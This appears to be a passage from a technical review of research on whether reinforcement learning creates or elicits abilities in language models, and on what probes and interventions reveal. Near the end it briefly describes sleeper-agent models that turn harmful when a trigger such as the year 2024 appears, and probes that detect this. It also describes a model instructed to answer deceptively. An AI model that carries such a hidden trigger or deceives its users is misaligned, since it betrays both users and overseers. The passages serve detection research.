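If reinforcement learning only brings out existing abilities, the base model should catch up with the trained one when both get enough attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), using open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the largest base model solved about 9 percent more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts per problem.

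The curves can cross because training concentrates a model's successes on fewer problems. Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves each on 10 percent of attempts. After training, the model solves one on 90 percent of attempts and never solves the other. Its pass@1 has risen from 10 to 45 percent, but its pass@64 has fallen from nearly 100 percent to 50. Yue and colleagues saw this pattern develop during their own training run, in which pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256 fell.

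They also checked whether the base model might have written the trained model's solutions. For two competition problems, they measured the probability the base model assigned to each solution. The trained model's solutions were about as probable as the base model's own most likely solutions. Two problems are a small sample, but the result is consistent with the curves.

The comparison depends on how the evaluator samples. Chen and colleagues found that raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, lowers accuracy with one attempt but helps with many, because the attempts differ more. Reinforcement learning tends to make a model's output less varied, and that alone could make a trained model score below its base model when both get many attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's. The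 trained model scored slightly higher than before but still below the base model.

Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from solutions written by a stronger one, had a different effect. The distilled model that Yue and colleagues tested did better than its base model at every k, which suggests that it learned ways of solving problems that the base model did not have.

### Lucky guesses and the choice of k

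A large k gives a model many chances to guess. Answers in AIME, a mathematics competition in the study, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picks one at random has a 12 percent chance of being right at least once in 128 attempts and a 64 percent chance in 1,024. Yue and colleagues therefore read the working behind correct answers to the problems that the models rarely solved. On a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had answered 25 of these hard questions correctly at least once, and for 24 of them at least one attempt had sound working. The same was true of five out of six on AIME, leaving out one unclear case. The curves also crossed in programming, where guessing is less of a concern because a program has to pass a set of tests.

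No value of k, the number of attempts allowed per problem, is the right one for this comparison. The trained models solve more problems at k = 1, but the base models often solve more at k = 128. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomically large k, even a program that picks tokens at random would find a correct solution. They reply that their base models succeed within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is a practical number to run. But those attempts are useful only to someone who can recognise the right answer. Chen and colleagues point out that pass@k amounts to letting an oracle that already knows the tests choose the best of k attempts.

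Whether the base model "already had" the ability therefore depends partly on the definition. If a capability requires reliable success, as Harding and Sharadin propose, a model that solves a problem only once in a hundred attempts, however it is prompted, lacks the capability, and training that raises the rate to 90 percent teaches it. If occasional success is enough, the model had the capability before training. The results of Yue and colleagues are strong evidence that the base models could already produce the solutions, but they do not settle which definition to use.

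### Training that starts from zero

A clearer test would use problems that the base model effectively never solves. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) based such a test on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a small programming language to describe the factories and wrote new puzzles, so that no model could have read the solutions. In one family of puzzles, the factory must accept every robot whose tape contains a given sequence of colours.

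Before training, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters, solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each. After training, it solved all of them. Zero successes in 12,800 attempts is much stronger evidence than zero in 128, because it puts the average chance of success per attempt below about 0.023 percent.

Ordinary reinforcement learning did not teach the model to solve these puzzles. When every attempt fails, all attempts get the same reward, so training can't favor the better ones. Sun and colleagues therefore began by rewarding each attempt for the share of test cases it passed. The model's attempts improved, although it still hardly ever solved a whole puzzle. They then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1 percent for about 450 training steps, then rose sharply to nearly 100 percent.

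Reinforcement learning can take a model from almost never solving a kind of problem to always solving it, but this does not always work. On a harder family of puzzles, the model's success rate stayed at zero even with partial credit. In another experiment, on programs that simulate bouncing balls, the trained model could combine skills it had practised separately, but it scored near zero on problems that needed a different kind of solution.

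A model may also score zero before training because it has the necessary skills but makes too many mistakes to use them together. Imagine a model that adds two five-digit numbers column by column and gets each column right 30 percent of the time. Its chance of getting the whole sum right is 0.3^5, or about 0.24 percent, so it will usually fail all of 128 attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each column to 70 percent, it gets about 17 percent of the sums right. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* generalizes this argument and tests it on invented systems of algebra. Models trained only on single operations were then tested on problems with two to five operations, and their success rates on these longer problems closely followed the product of their success rates on the separate steps.

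This kind of training brings out a model's existing ability to add columns of digits and gives it a new ability to add long numbers. Some of the disagreement about reinforcement learning is therefore only about whether to describe the steps or the whole task.

### Agents and the capability boundary

Yue and colleagues suggested that reinforcement learning might do more if models could interact with an environment over several turns. Several studies in 2026 looked at agents, which are models that can take actions such as running a search before they answer. The data company Databricks trained one to search large document collections. According to *KARL* (2026), after three rounds of training on biomedical questions, the best of the agent's two attempts scored higher than the best of the original model's 16 attempts. In another set of questions, the original model failed some in all 16 attempts,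 and the trained agent solved 37.2 percent of these in at least some of its attempts.

The 37.2 percent figure is weak evidence of new ability, because 16 failures are consistent with a success rate of up to 17 percent. A model that solves a question on 5 percent of attempts will fail 16 times in a row 44 percent of the time. If it then tries another 16 times with no training in between, it has a 56 percent chance of at least one success. The improvement at every k is better evidence, because Yue and colleagues found the opposite.

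Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, propose a more precise test. Their measure, PASS@(k,T), is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt allows up to T rounds of searching. The number of rounds matters because some questions need several searches in order. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, an agent must first find out who the director is, and repeating that first search many times would not help.

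A model's capability boundary at T can be defined as the set of problems for which PASS@(k,T) stays above zero as k grows without limit. By this definition, training expands capability if the trained model's boundary contains a problem that the original model's does not. Training improves efficiency if, on a problem both models can solve, the trained model is more likely to succeed in one attempt.

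In one experiment, a model trained by reinforcement learning solved 81 of 100 two-step questions at least once in 64 attempts, and the original model solved 77. The trained model solved five questions that the original missed, and missed one that the original solved. With a single attempt, it did slightly worse than the original (33.5 against 36.3 percent), so its advantage appeared only with more attempts. A third model, trained on worked examples for the same training questions, solved 73 in 64 attempts.

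The evidence that the boundary expanded is weak. If training had no effect, six questions would still split five to one or more unevenly about 22 percent of the time. On mathematics problems, which were not part of the training, the same two models also differed on six questions, with three gained and three lost. The difference between the two training methods is more convincing, because the reinforcement-trained model solved nine questions that the model trained on examples did not, and the reverse happened once. Zhai and colleagues also conclude that reinforcement learning worked by "reweighting", which made the original model's more successful strategies more common without adding many new ones. Yue and colleagues describe the effect of reinforcement learning in a similar way.

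The definition is also flawed, because taken literally it puts every problem inside every model's boundary, leaving nothing for training to add. A language model gives every possible sequence of tokens some probability, however small, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually produce any answer. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, propose using accessible support instead, the set of behaviours a model can produce within a realistic budget. Training elicits a capability if it makes behaviours in this set more common, and creates one if it adds behaviours to the set.

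Their analysis also shows why the starting probability matters so much. In a common form of reinforcement learning, training maximises reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the base model. The ideal result multiplies the base model's probability for each answer by e^(reward/β), then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. With a reward of 1 for right answers, 0 for wrong ones, and β = 0.2, the odds of a right answer rise by a factor of about 148. A 1 percent chance becomes 60 percent, which in practice looks like a new ability. A chance of one in a billion becomes about one in seven million, so the model still almost never gives the right answer.

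Li and Liu conclude that knowing whether a model was trained with supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning is not enough to tell whether training created a capability or brought out an existing one. Supervised fine-tuning can create a capability if the examples contain solutions the model could not have found itself, as seems to happen in distillation. Reinforcement learning that keeps the model close to the base model may only bring out capabilities the base model already had.

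### How much did the data have to supply?

Donoway and colleagues look at the training data instead of the model's attempts. A few examples should be enough to bring out an ability the model already has, but if the model lacks the ability, the examples have to supply it. Their metric, excess description length, measures in bits how much the examples supply.

The calculation treats prediction as compression. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of one half, recording that answer takes one bit, and if it gives a probability of 1/1,024, it takes ten. Suppose that Alice and Bob have identical copies of a model and the same list of questions, but only Alice has the answers. She sends Bob the first answer, compressed using the model's predictions, and both of them train their copies on it. They do the same with the next answer, and so on. Alice never sends the model's parameters, yet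 Bob ends up with the same trained model. The excess description length is

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L

where ℓᵢ is the number of bits for answer i just before the model trains on it, and L is the average number of bits that the finished model needs for a new answer. The sum in brackets is everything Alice sent. Subtracting n × L removes what the finished model still cannot predict, and leaves the information from the examples that went into the model and helps with new questions.

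Suppose there are 1,000 addition problems and a model needs 10 bits to encode each answer it can't predict. One model can already add, but the prompt doesn't make clear that it should give the sum. As Donoway and colleagues note, "What is 2 + 2?" could also call for "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". If two examples make the task clear and the model then predicts every answer perfectly, its EDL is 20 bits. Another model has to learn addition and needs 10 bits for each of the first 500 answers before it can predict the rest, so its EDL is 5,000 bits. If the answers are random numbers, a model may memorise them, but the 1,000 training answers take 10,000 bits and 1,000 new ones would take the trained model another 10,000, so the EDL is 0.

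The way the information builds up can also help show whether training taught an ability or brought it out. Teaching often requires examples of many separate things. A model learning column addition from scratch might have to see all 100 pairs of digits, which would take about 520 random examples on average. In such cases, Donoway and colleagues expect each example to contribute more as the model nears having seen them all, and less after that. When training only brings out an ability, most of the information should come from the first few examples. Learning the answer format also causes a burst of information at the start, so they recommend scoring only the answer itself.

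Researchers can calculate excess description length from ordinary training records. But it depends on the training method as well as the model, and no particular number of bits separates eliciting from teaching. Donoway and colleagues support their predictions here with simplified mathematical models, not with experiments on language models. They also define the measure for training on examples with known answers, so it does not directly apply to reinforcement learning, which most of the dispute is about.

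### The answer depends on the starting point

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that asking whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities makes no sense without saying what the base model can already do. Qu suggests measuring, before training, how often the model produces a complete solution and whether it can carry out each step when told which step to do. If complete solutions are common enough, training can amplify them. If the model can carry out the steps but rarely puts them together, the problem is composition. If it can't carry out some of the steps, it probably needs to learn them from examples before reinforcement learning can help.

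Qu tested this with two operations on strings of five digits. F moves the first digit to the end, so 57204 becomes 72045. G adds three to the first digit and drops any carry, so 57204 becomes 87204. Each problem required two to four operations, including both F and G. Small models first learned from examples of F, G or combinations of the two. They then all went through the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded only complete solutions. The table gives some of the results on 150 new problems, in percent.

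| Model | Examples before reinforcement learning | pass@1, before and after | pass@64, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | F and G | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | F, G and 100 combinations | 6 → 45 | 18 → 48 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | F, G and 300 combinations | 75 → 99 | 89 → 100 |
| Gemma-3-1B | F and G | 0 → 48 | 0 → 50 |

The Qwen model could perform both operations perfectly, but it never produced a complete solution and so never earned a reward. With 100 examples of combinations, it occasionally succeeded, and reinforcement learning then raised both pass@1 and pass@64. With 300 examples, it was already good before reinforcement learning, which then mostly raised pass@1, much as Yue and colleagues found.

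Rare successes were enough for training to improve Google's Gemma model, which seems to be an exception because it had scored zero on the new problems in 64 attempts each. Qu checked the 2,000 training problems and found that the model had solved six of them at least once in 64 attempts. If it solved each of the six only once, its success rate was about 0.005 percent. At that rate, the 9,600 attempts at new problems would produce about half a success on average, so a score of zero is unsurprising.

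This helps reconcile the conflicting results. Yue and colleagues studied models that could already produce complete solutions, so training mostly amplified those solutions. Sun and colleagues started with a model that could not produce complete solutions, and partial credit helped it start producing them. Qu's experiments support the claim that complete solutions have to be within reach, but they don't yet show that testing the separate steps improves the prediction. Some models that had learned G only from combinations could use it in complete solutions but almost always failed when asked to do G alone, so a test of separate steps can miss a skill that the model has.

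### Comparing a network before and after fine-tuning

A model's success rate cannot show whether an ability that has disappeared from its behaviour is still inside it. In an early study of this question, *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) compared the insides of networks before and after fine-tuning. They trained small transformers to count letters in strings, mostly the letter a, and then fine-tuned them to count the letter b. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string contained exactly one more b than a, so a network could get the right answer by counting the a's as before and adding one.

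Jain and colleagues use the term "wrapper" for a small addition that changes what a network does with an ability without removing the ability. Several tests suggested that fine-tuning added roughly this. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, which changes the parameters only slightly at each step, a network no longer gave the number of a's, but a probe could often still recover that number from its activations. Removing just 5 to 15 neurons brought back much of the original behaviour and made the network worse at its new task.

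The researchers also took small language models that had learned to write stories with plot twists and fine-tuned them to avoid twists. After one kind of fine-tuning, only 12 percent of a model's stories had a twist, the same as for a model that had never seen twists in its original training. The researchers then trained both models to write twists. After 30 updates, 56 percent of the first model's stories had a twist, compared with 31 percent of the second's. The second model needed thousands of updates to reach 81 percent. Since the two models had started at the same rate, the difference in learning speed is evidence that fine-tuning had hidden the ability without deleting it.

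Fine-tuning did not always leave the old ability intact. With a higher learning rate, and when the original training had included few examples of the new task, the probes recovered less of the old count. The networks were also tiny by today's standards, and most of the tasks were artificial. Jain and colleagues say that a network has a capability if a simple readout from some layer gives the right result. By that definition, a network that computes the number of a's but never uses that number can still count them. The experiments with removed neurons and retraining are better evidence because they brought the old behaviour back.

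## If a property can be read from a network's activations, does the network use it?

A network does not necessarily use a property that can be read from its activations. After fine-tuning, the networks that Jain and colleagues studied no longer gave a certain count as their answer, but probes could often still recover it. A successful probe is evidence that the activations contain a property, though that conclusion needs some controls. Showing that the network uses the property takes a different kind of experiment.

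### How a probe works

To build a probe, researchers run the network on many inputs, record the activations at one place inside it, and label each recording with the property they are interested in. For addition, they might record one layer's activations at the equals sign in thousands of sums and label each recording with the right answer. They then train a second, much smaller program to predict the label from the recording. The network itself does not change. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the simplest kind, the linear probe, as

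ŷ = g(Wh + b)

where h is the list of activations, W and b are numbers that the probe learns, and ŷ is its prediction. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. If the property is a number, g usually leaves this total as it is. If the property is a category, the probe computes one total for each category and g turns the totals into probabilities. Some researchers use a small neural network as the probe instead, because it can pick up more complicated patterns.

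The probe's score is its accuracy (or its average error, if the property is a number) on recordings left out of its training.

### A sum that nobody needs

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, describe a network small enough to check by hand. It takes three numbers, i, j and k, and returns their sum. Between the input and the output it has three units:

A = i + j

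B = i + j + k

C = k

output = 0 × A + 1 × B + 0 × C

If we put in 2, 3 and 4, then A is 5, B is 9, C is 4 and the output is 9. A probe for i + j can copy A and be right every time, and a probe for k can copy C. But only B affects the output. If we change A from 5 to 100, the output is 0 × 100 + 1 × 9 + 0 × 4, which is still 9, and changing C makes no difference either. B adds all three numbers at once, but someone who saw only the two probe results might conclude that the network adds the first two numbers and then adds the third.

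Geiger and colleagues designed this network as a demonstration, but ordinary training can also leave unused information in the activations. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compared networks trained on tasks that required a grammatical property, such as verb tense, with networks trained on tasks that did not. Probes recovered the property about equally well from both. The circle of months that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B, a larger model, is similar because the model does not seem to use it for arithmetic.

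### When the probe does the work

A probe can also score highly because of its own computation rather than the network's. Neuroscientists call one version of this problem "decoding from the retina". *Probing Artificial Neural Networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) explains that a powerful enough program might identify objects from the activity of the retina, but this would not mean that the retina recognises objects. By the data processing inequality, a calculation cannot add information about the input that was missing from the data it started with. Each layer of a network works on the output of earlier layers, so if a probe can recover a property from a late layer, a powerful enough probe can also recover it from an early one, or from the input itself.

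Suppose a layer's activations identify the numbers 23 and 34, but the network has not added them yet. A probe that can add will still return 57. Using a linear probe does not always prevent this. In the network with three units, a linear probe on the raw inputs can compute i + j before the network has done anything, by giving i and j a weight of 1 and k a weight of 0.

Comparing a probe's accuracy across layers can help show whether the probe is computing the property itself. Nikankin and colleagues' probe for sums did well only from the sixteenth layer onwards, which suggests that it was not doing the addition. A probe that could add would have done well at earlier layers too, but only if both numbers had already reached the position it was examining.

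### Control tasks

A probe can also succeed by memorising. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, worked with ELMo, an early language model, and trained probes to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. They then created a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. "Dog" might always have label 17, for example. Grammar is no help in predicting these labels, so a probe has to learn them one word at a time. Their measure is

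selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The table shows their results for three probes, in percent and percentage points.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units learned random labels almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3 percent accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo represents grammar. Cutting the probe to 10 units made it much worse at learning random labels but barely reduced its accuracy on real ones. Penalising large weights, or training the part-of-speech probes on fewer examples, could also help. Dropout, a popular method that switches off random units during training, did not reliably help.

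Measuring selectivity can also change which layer looks better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0 points). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to tell which word is present, which helps a probe memorise.

For properties that are numbers, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) uses a similar measure, in which the control is the same data with the correct values shuffled:

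error reduction = 1 − (error on the real values / error on the shuffled values)

If a probe for sums is off by an average of 2 with the real values and 20 with shuffled ones, its error reduction is 0.9. An error reduction of 0 means the probe does no better with the real values than with the shuffled ones.

A probe might score well by using a shortcut, so it has to be compared with a control that can use the same shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether copying an internal state from a model's written reasoning into another run would recover the right answer. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting how early a state came. The paper therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes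 in the main analysis beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

### What control tasks miss

A control task with random labels can detect a probe that memorises answers, but not one that calculates them. Suppose the control task for addition assigns a random answer to each pair of numbers, and we test the probe on new pairs. No probe could predict those answers, so accuracy on the control task would be close to zero. A probe that did all the adding itself would still do well on real addition, so it would look highly selective.

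Selectivity also depends on how many different inputs the control probe has to memorise. When Geiger and colleagues gave random labels to combinations of several words, the control probes did little better than chance because there were so many combinations. For a handful of words such as "every" and "no", the probes could memorise all the labels, and selectivity fell to nearly zero.

Another objection is that the control score may depend on the activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the model. This probe got 74 percent of the random labels right, which made it look like the least selective probe in the paper, although the other experiments suggested otherwise. The paper questioned the assumption that activations can contain nothing relevant to random labels. The objection seems right, because activations that clearly identify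 a word make it easier to learn any label attached to that word.

Researchers can also measure how easily a probe recovers a property, not just whether it can. Barez and colleagues describe a proposal by Voita and Titov to score probes by minimum description length, which counts a probe's complexity as well as its errors, much as Donoway and colleagues counted the bits that Alice had to send to Bob. A property is more strongly encoded if a simpler probe can recover it. This deals with the retina problem more directly than random labels do, since a probe that adds two numbers should be more complex than one that only copies their sum. But it doesn't show whether the network uses the sum.

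### Sentiment in a random network

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so it makes a good null model, a comparison system known to lack the ability in question. Neuroscientists used a dead salmon in a similar way in 2009, putting it in a brain scanner and showing it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analysis methods found spots in its brain where activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The methods tested a great many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some matched by chance.

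In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), researchers gave a BERT network with random weights 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews. They averaged the activations over each sentence and looked for patterns that correlated with whether the review was positive. Some correlations passed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The researchers deliberately did not correct for multiple tests, and they expected that doing so would remove these correlations. But a simple probe also predicted the sentiment of new sentences better than chance.

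A probe can predict a review's sentiment even from the activations of a random network. The network turns different words into different activations, so the probe can learn that the activations for "awful" usually come with negative reviews. The information was already in the sentences, and the activations still contain it.

The researchers propose comparing a trained network with many randomised copies instead of with guessing. They train the same kind of probe on each of B copies and calculate

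p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the trained network) / (B + 1)

If 7 of 100 copies match or beat the trained network, p is 8/101, or about 8 percent, which is above the usual 5 percent threshold. The lowest possible p with 100 copies is 1/101, or about 1 percent.

They applied this test to a trained BERT and 1,000 film-review sentences. Probes on every layer predicted sentiment much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were. The other layers can still carry information about parts of speech, since much of it is already present in the codes that the network first assigns to words and remains after they pass through random layers. The test measures how much the trained layers improve on that baseline.

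The result therefore depends on which parts of the network the researchers randomise. They also trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M, a small language model. This time they kept the trained word codes and randomised only the layers after them. Probes on the word codes explained about 45 percent of the variation in location, compared with about 38 percent for probes on the output of the random layers. Probes on the final layers of the trained network did significantly better than those on the random layers, which is evidence that training those layers improved the information about location.

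### Does the prediction follow the input?

A probe may also rely on something that merely accompanied the property in the probe's training data. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish weak from strong decodability. A property is weakly decodable if a probe predicts it correctly on new examples of the kind the probe was trained on. It is strongly decodable if the same probe, without further training, still gives the right value when someone changes the part of the input on which the property depends. The test for strong decodability closely resembles Harding and Sharadin's test by changed inputs, but is applied to the probe instead of the model's answers.

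One example is a probe for the height of whatever object a robot has been told to pick up. If that object is a red mug throughout the training data, the probe may have learned only to track the mug. Changing the instruction to "pick up the blue bowl" would show whether it had.

Bhardwaj and colleagues studied π0.5, a model that controls a robot using camera images and written instructions. They trained a linear probe to predict how much of a task remained, and it accounted for 95 percent of the variation. They then changed instructions such as "put the pear onto the plate" to "put the apple onto the plate" without changing the images. The probe's predictions barely changed, even though the robot had made no progress on the new task. Progress was therefore only weakly decodable with this probe.

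They next trained a probe on a deeper layer and included examples with changed instructions, which they labelled as showing no progress. This probe did respond to the instruction, but on ordinary examples it accounted for only 33 percent of the variation. They conclude that progress is strongly decodable after all, but the evidence doesn't meet their own definition, because they trained the probe on the same kind of change that they used to test it.

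Even strong decodability leaves open whether the model uses the property. To test that, they changed the activations so that the probe would report more progress:

new h = h + (d / ‖w‖²) × w

Here w is the probe's list of weights, d is the desired change in the probe's prediction, and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. If the model relied on this signal, the robot should have acted as if it were further along. But probes on later layers detected no change, and the robot's actions did not match those from later in the task. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that progress is not steerable, although they made the change in only one layer and along only one direction.

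### Removing what the probe reads

Amnesic probing tests for use by removing a property from the activations and checking whether the network's behaviour changes. For a linear probe with weights w, the formula is

new h = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) × w

where h·w is the total that the probe gets by multiplying the activations by its weights and adding up the results. After the change, that total is zero for every input, so the probe can no longer detect the property. Another probe might still find it, so researchers usually train a new one and repeat the process several times.

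*Amnesic Probing* (2020) removed properties such as part of speech from BERT's activations and measured how well the model then predicted words. It found that a probe's high accuracy on a property did not mean that BERT used that property for its predictions.

Removal can work or mislead in the network that adds three numbers. With inputs of 2, 3 and 4, its units (A, B, C) hold (5, 9, 4). A probe that copies i + j from A has the weights (1, 0, 0). Removing what it detects changes the units to (0, 9, 4) and leaves the output at 9, so we correctly conclude that the network does not use A. But i + j also equals B − C, so a probe with the weights (0, 1, −1) is just as accurate. Removing what this probe detects changes the units to (5, 6.5, 6.5) and the output to 6.5, which could mislead us into concluding that the network uses i + j.

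The two probes detect the same property with perfect accuracy. Removing it has no effect in the first case but ruins the answer in the second, because the second removal also alters B, the total the network does use. Barez and colleagues warn that removal can damage other information in this way, or leave some of the target property behind. They add that unchanged behaviour does not prove the information is unused, since the network may have another copy or another route to the answer.

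### Readable but inert, influential but hard to read

Information can also affect a network's answer when a probe can barely detect it. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) found mismatches in both directions between what a probe could detect and what affected the answer. They studied a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and keeps a running list of numbers for each patch. It keeps another list for a summary position, which collects information about the whole image and is used to produce the answer. They trained the network to count between one and ten black shapes, and it learned to do so without error.

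In one study, researchers trained linear probes to predict the number of objects in an image from activations at different positions and layers. They also copied activations from one image to another, a form of interchange intervention, to see whether the network's answer would change to match. One experiment used an image with two shapes and a second image with one shape removed and the other unchanged. When they copied the remaining shape's middle-layer activations from the two-shape image into the one-shape image, the network's answer changed from 1 to 2. The table compares the results of the probes and the copying.

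| Position | Middle layers | Final layers |
|---|---|---|
| Patches with shapes | Hard to read, but influence the answer | Easy to read, but do not influence the answer |
| Summary position | Easy to read, but does not influence the answer | Easy to read, and influences the answer |

In the final layers, probes recovered the count from patches containing shapes more than 90 percent of the time, but copying those patches had no effect on the answer. At the very end of the network, copying them can't have an effect, because the answer comes from the summary position and no later layer can use the patches.

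The middle-layer result is harder to explain. The patches may have contained the exact count in a form that the linear probes could not detect, but another experiment suggests that they contained only partial information. Huang and Chang copied a rectangle's activations from an image with three shapes into one with only the rectangle. The network's answer rose from 1 to 2 but never reached 3. They found similar patterns in 20 pairs of images, all with the same network and the same simple shapes. Even so, the result clearly shows that activations can matter when a probe does poorly on them.

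### Which parts of a probe's direction matter?

A linear probe's weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, but whatever lies closest to that direction does not necessarily drive the model's behaviour. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Decodability is Not Causality*, using a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google. They gave the model factual statements and instructed it to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. The probe distinguished true statements from false ones almost perfectly.

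They then used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as combinations of a few active features from a large set of candidates, in this case 16,384. They ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe's direction, and separately by how much small changes in them affected the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, though fewer than one would be expected by chance.

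Next, they removed groups of 16 features and measured, in percent, how often the model's answer changed and how far the probe's output moved.

| Features removed | Answers that changed | Change in the probe's output |
|---|---|---|
| High in both rankings | 12.1 | 4.9 |
| Closest to the probe's direction | 6.1 | 16.4 |
| Highest sensitivity | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| Largest contribution to the probe's output | 17.6 | 39.9 |
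| Random | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Removing the features closest to the probe's direction moved the probe's output more than three times as far as removing the features high in both rankings, but it changed only half as many answers. A feature can align closely with the probe and still matter little if it is rarely active. Choosing features by their contribution to the probe's output, which also depends on how active they are, worked much better.

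Removing the probe's entire direction changed 18.1 percent of the model's answers, so the direction as a whole did affect the model's behaviour. The study is evidence against judging a feature's importance from the probe's weights alone, but it doesn't suggest that the probe had found something irrelevant.

Tiwari and colleagues also did not find features that control the model's honesty. In a test with 800 statements, removing the features that were high in both rankings changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and the model's accuracy fell from 40 to 33 percent. These features seem to push the model towards saying "True", whether or not that is correct. The researchers note that most of their evidence comes from one model, one layer and one sparse autoencoder.

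### What a probe can establish

If a probe beats suitable controls, we can conclude that the activations contain information about the property in a form that this kind of probe can recover, at least for inputs like those in the test. A low score doesn't show that the information is absent, because a different probe might recover it. Barez and colleagues also recommend probes for comparing layers and for finding hypotheses to test by intervention.

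Probes may do little to narrow down where a network uses a piece of information. Geiger and colleagues trained BERT to judge how pairs of sentences were logically related, then looked for the places where it represented the relation between two phrases. Using probes, they could read this information at nearly every location they examined, and subtracting the control scores made little difference. Using interchange interventions, they found only a few locations where the information affected BERT's answer.

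For some purposes, the information only needs to be present in the activations. If a probe can recover a patient's name from activations that a hospital shares with a contractor, the hospital has a privacy problem whether or not the network uses the name. Some safety monitors also only need the information to be present. Barez and colleagues describe work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on models that behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt, such as a sign that the year is 2024, and then behave harmfully. The researchers took the model's average activations when it answered "yes" to questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", subtracted the average when it answered "no", and used the difference as the direction for a probe. In more than 99 percent of comparisons, the probe gave a higher score to an input with the trigger than to one without it.

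The progress probe for π0.5 was also useful as a monitor, even though changing the signal did not steer the robot. When the robot met unfamiliar conditions, the predicted progress tended to stall, and a simple alarm based on these stalls was competitive with detectors trained on labelled examples. But both monitors depend on a correlation between the activations and the behaviour, which may no longer hold if developers retrain the model or use it in new conditions. They would then need to test the monitor again.

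## What do interventions on a network's activations establish?

In an intervention, researchers change some of a network's activations while it processes an input, whereas a probe only reads them. They let the rest of the computation run as usual and compare the output with the original one. Nothing else differs between the two runs, so any change in the output must come from the altered activations. The conclusions researchers can draw from that change depend on the replacement values they used.

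### Removing a part

The simplest intervention is ablation, in which researchers replace the output of part of the network with zeros, or with its average over many inputs, and measure how much worse the network does. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) ablated attention heads in three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that copy information from one position in the text to another. The prompts covered arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times, with factual questions as a control.

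Quirke set a head's output to zero at every position and recorded how far the logarithm of the right answer's probability fell. Some heads matter for everything a model does, so the study ranked heads by

selectivity = damage to one kind of prompt − largest damage to any other kind

Removing five attention heads from Qwen2.5-7B cut the probability of the right answer to clock-time problems by a factor of about 6.5 on (geometric) average, and by no more than about 1.6 for any other kind of prompt. Of the 18 combinations of model and prompt type, 13 had a set of five heads that was cleanly selective in this way.

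We can conclude that Qwen relies on those five heads for clock-time problems, but not that the heads add times, because the same damage would follow if they only kept track of which numbers were hours. Some of the damage may also come from giving later layers an unfamiliar input, if the heads never normally output zero.

An ablation that does no damage doesn't show that the part is unimportant, because the network may have a backup. Suppose that two heads each pass later layers a signal for whether to carry a 1, and that either head is enough. Removing just one of them has no effect, so someone who tests heads one at a time will decide that neither matters, even though removing both ruins every sum with a carry. Testing heads in combination helps. Quirke measured all 31 combinations of the heads in each selected set, and found that some kinds of prompt depended mainly on one head and others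 on several together. But each extra head doubles the number of combinations, so nobody can try them all in a model with a thousand heads.

### Putting activations back

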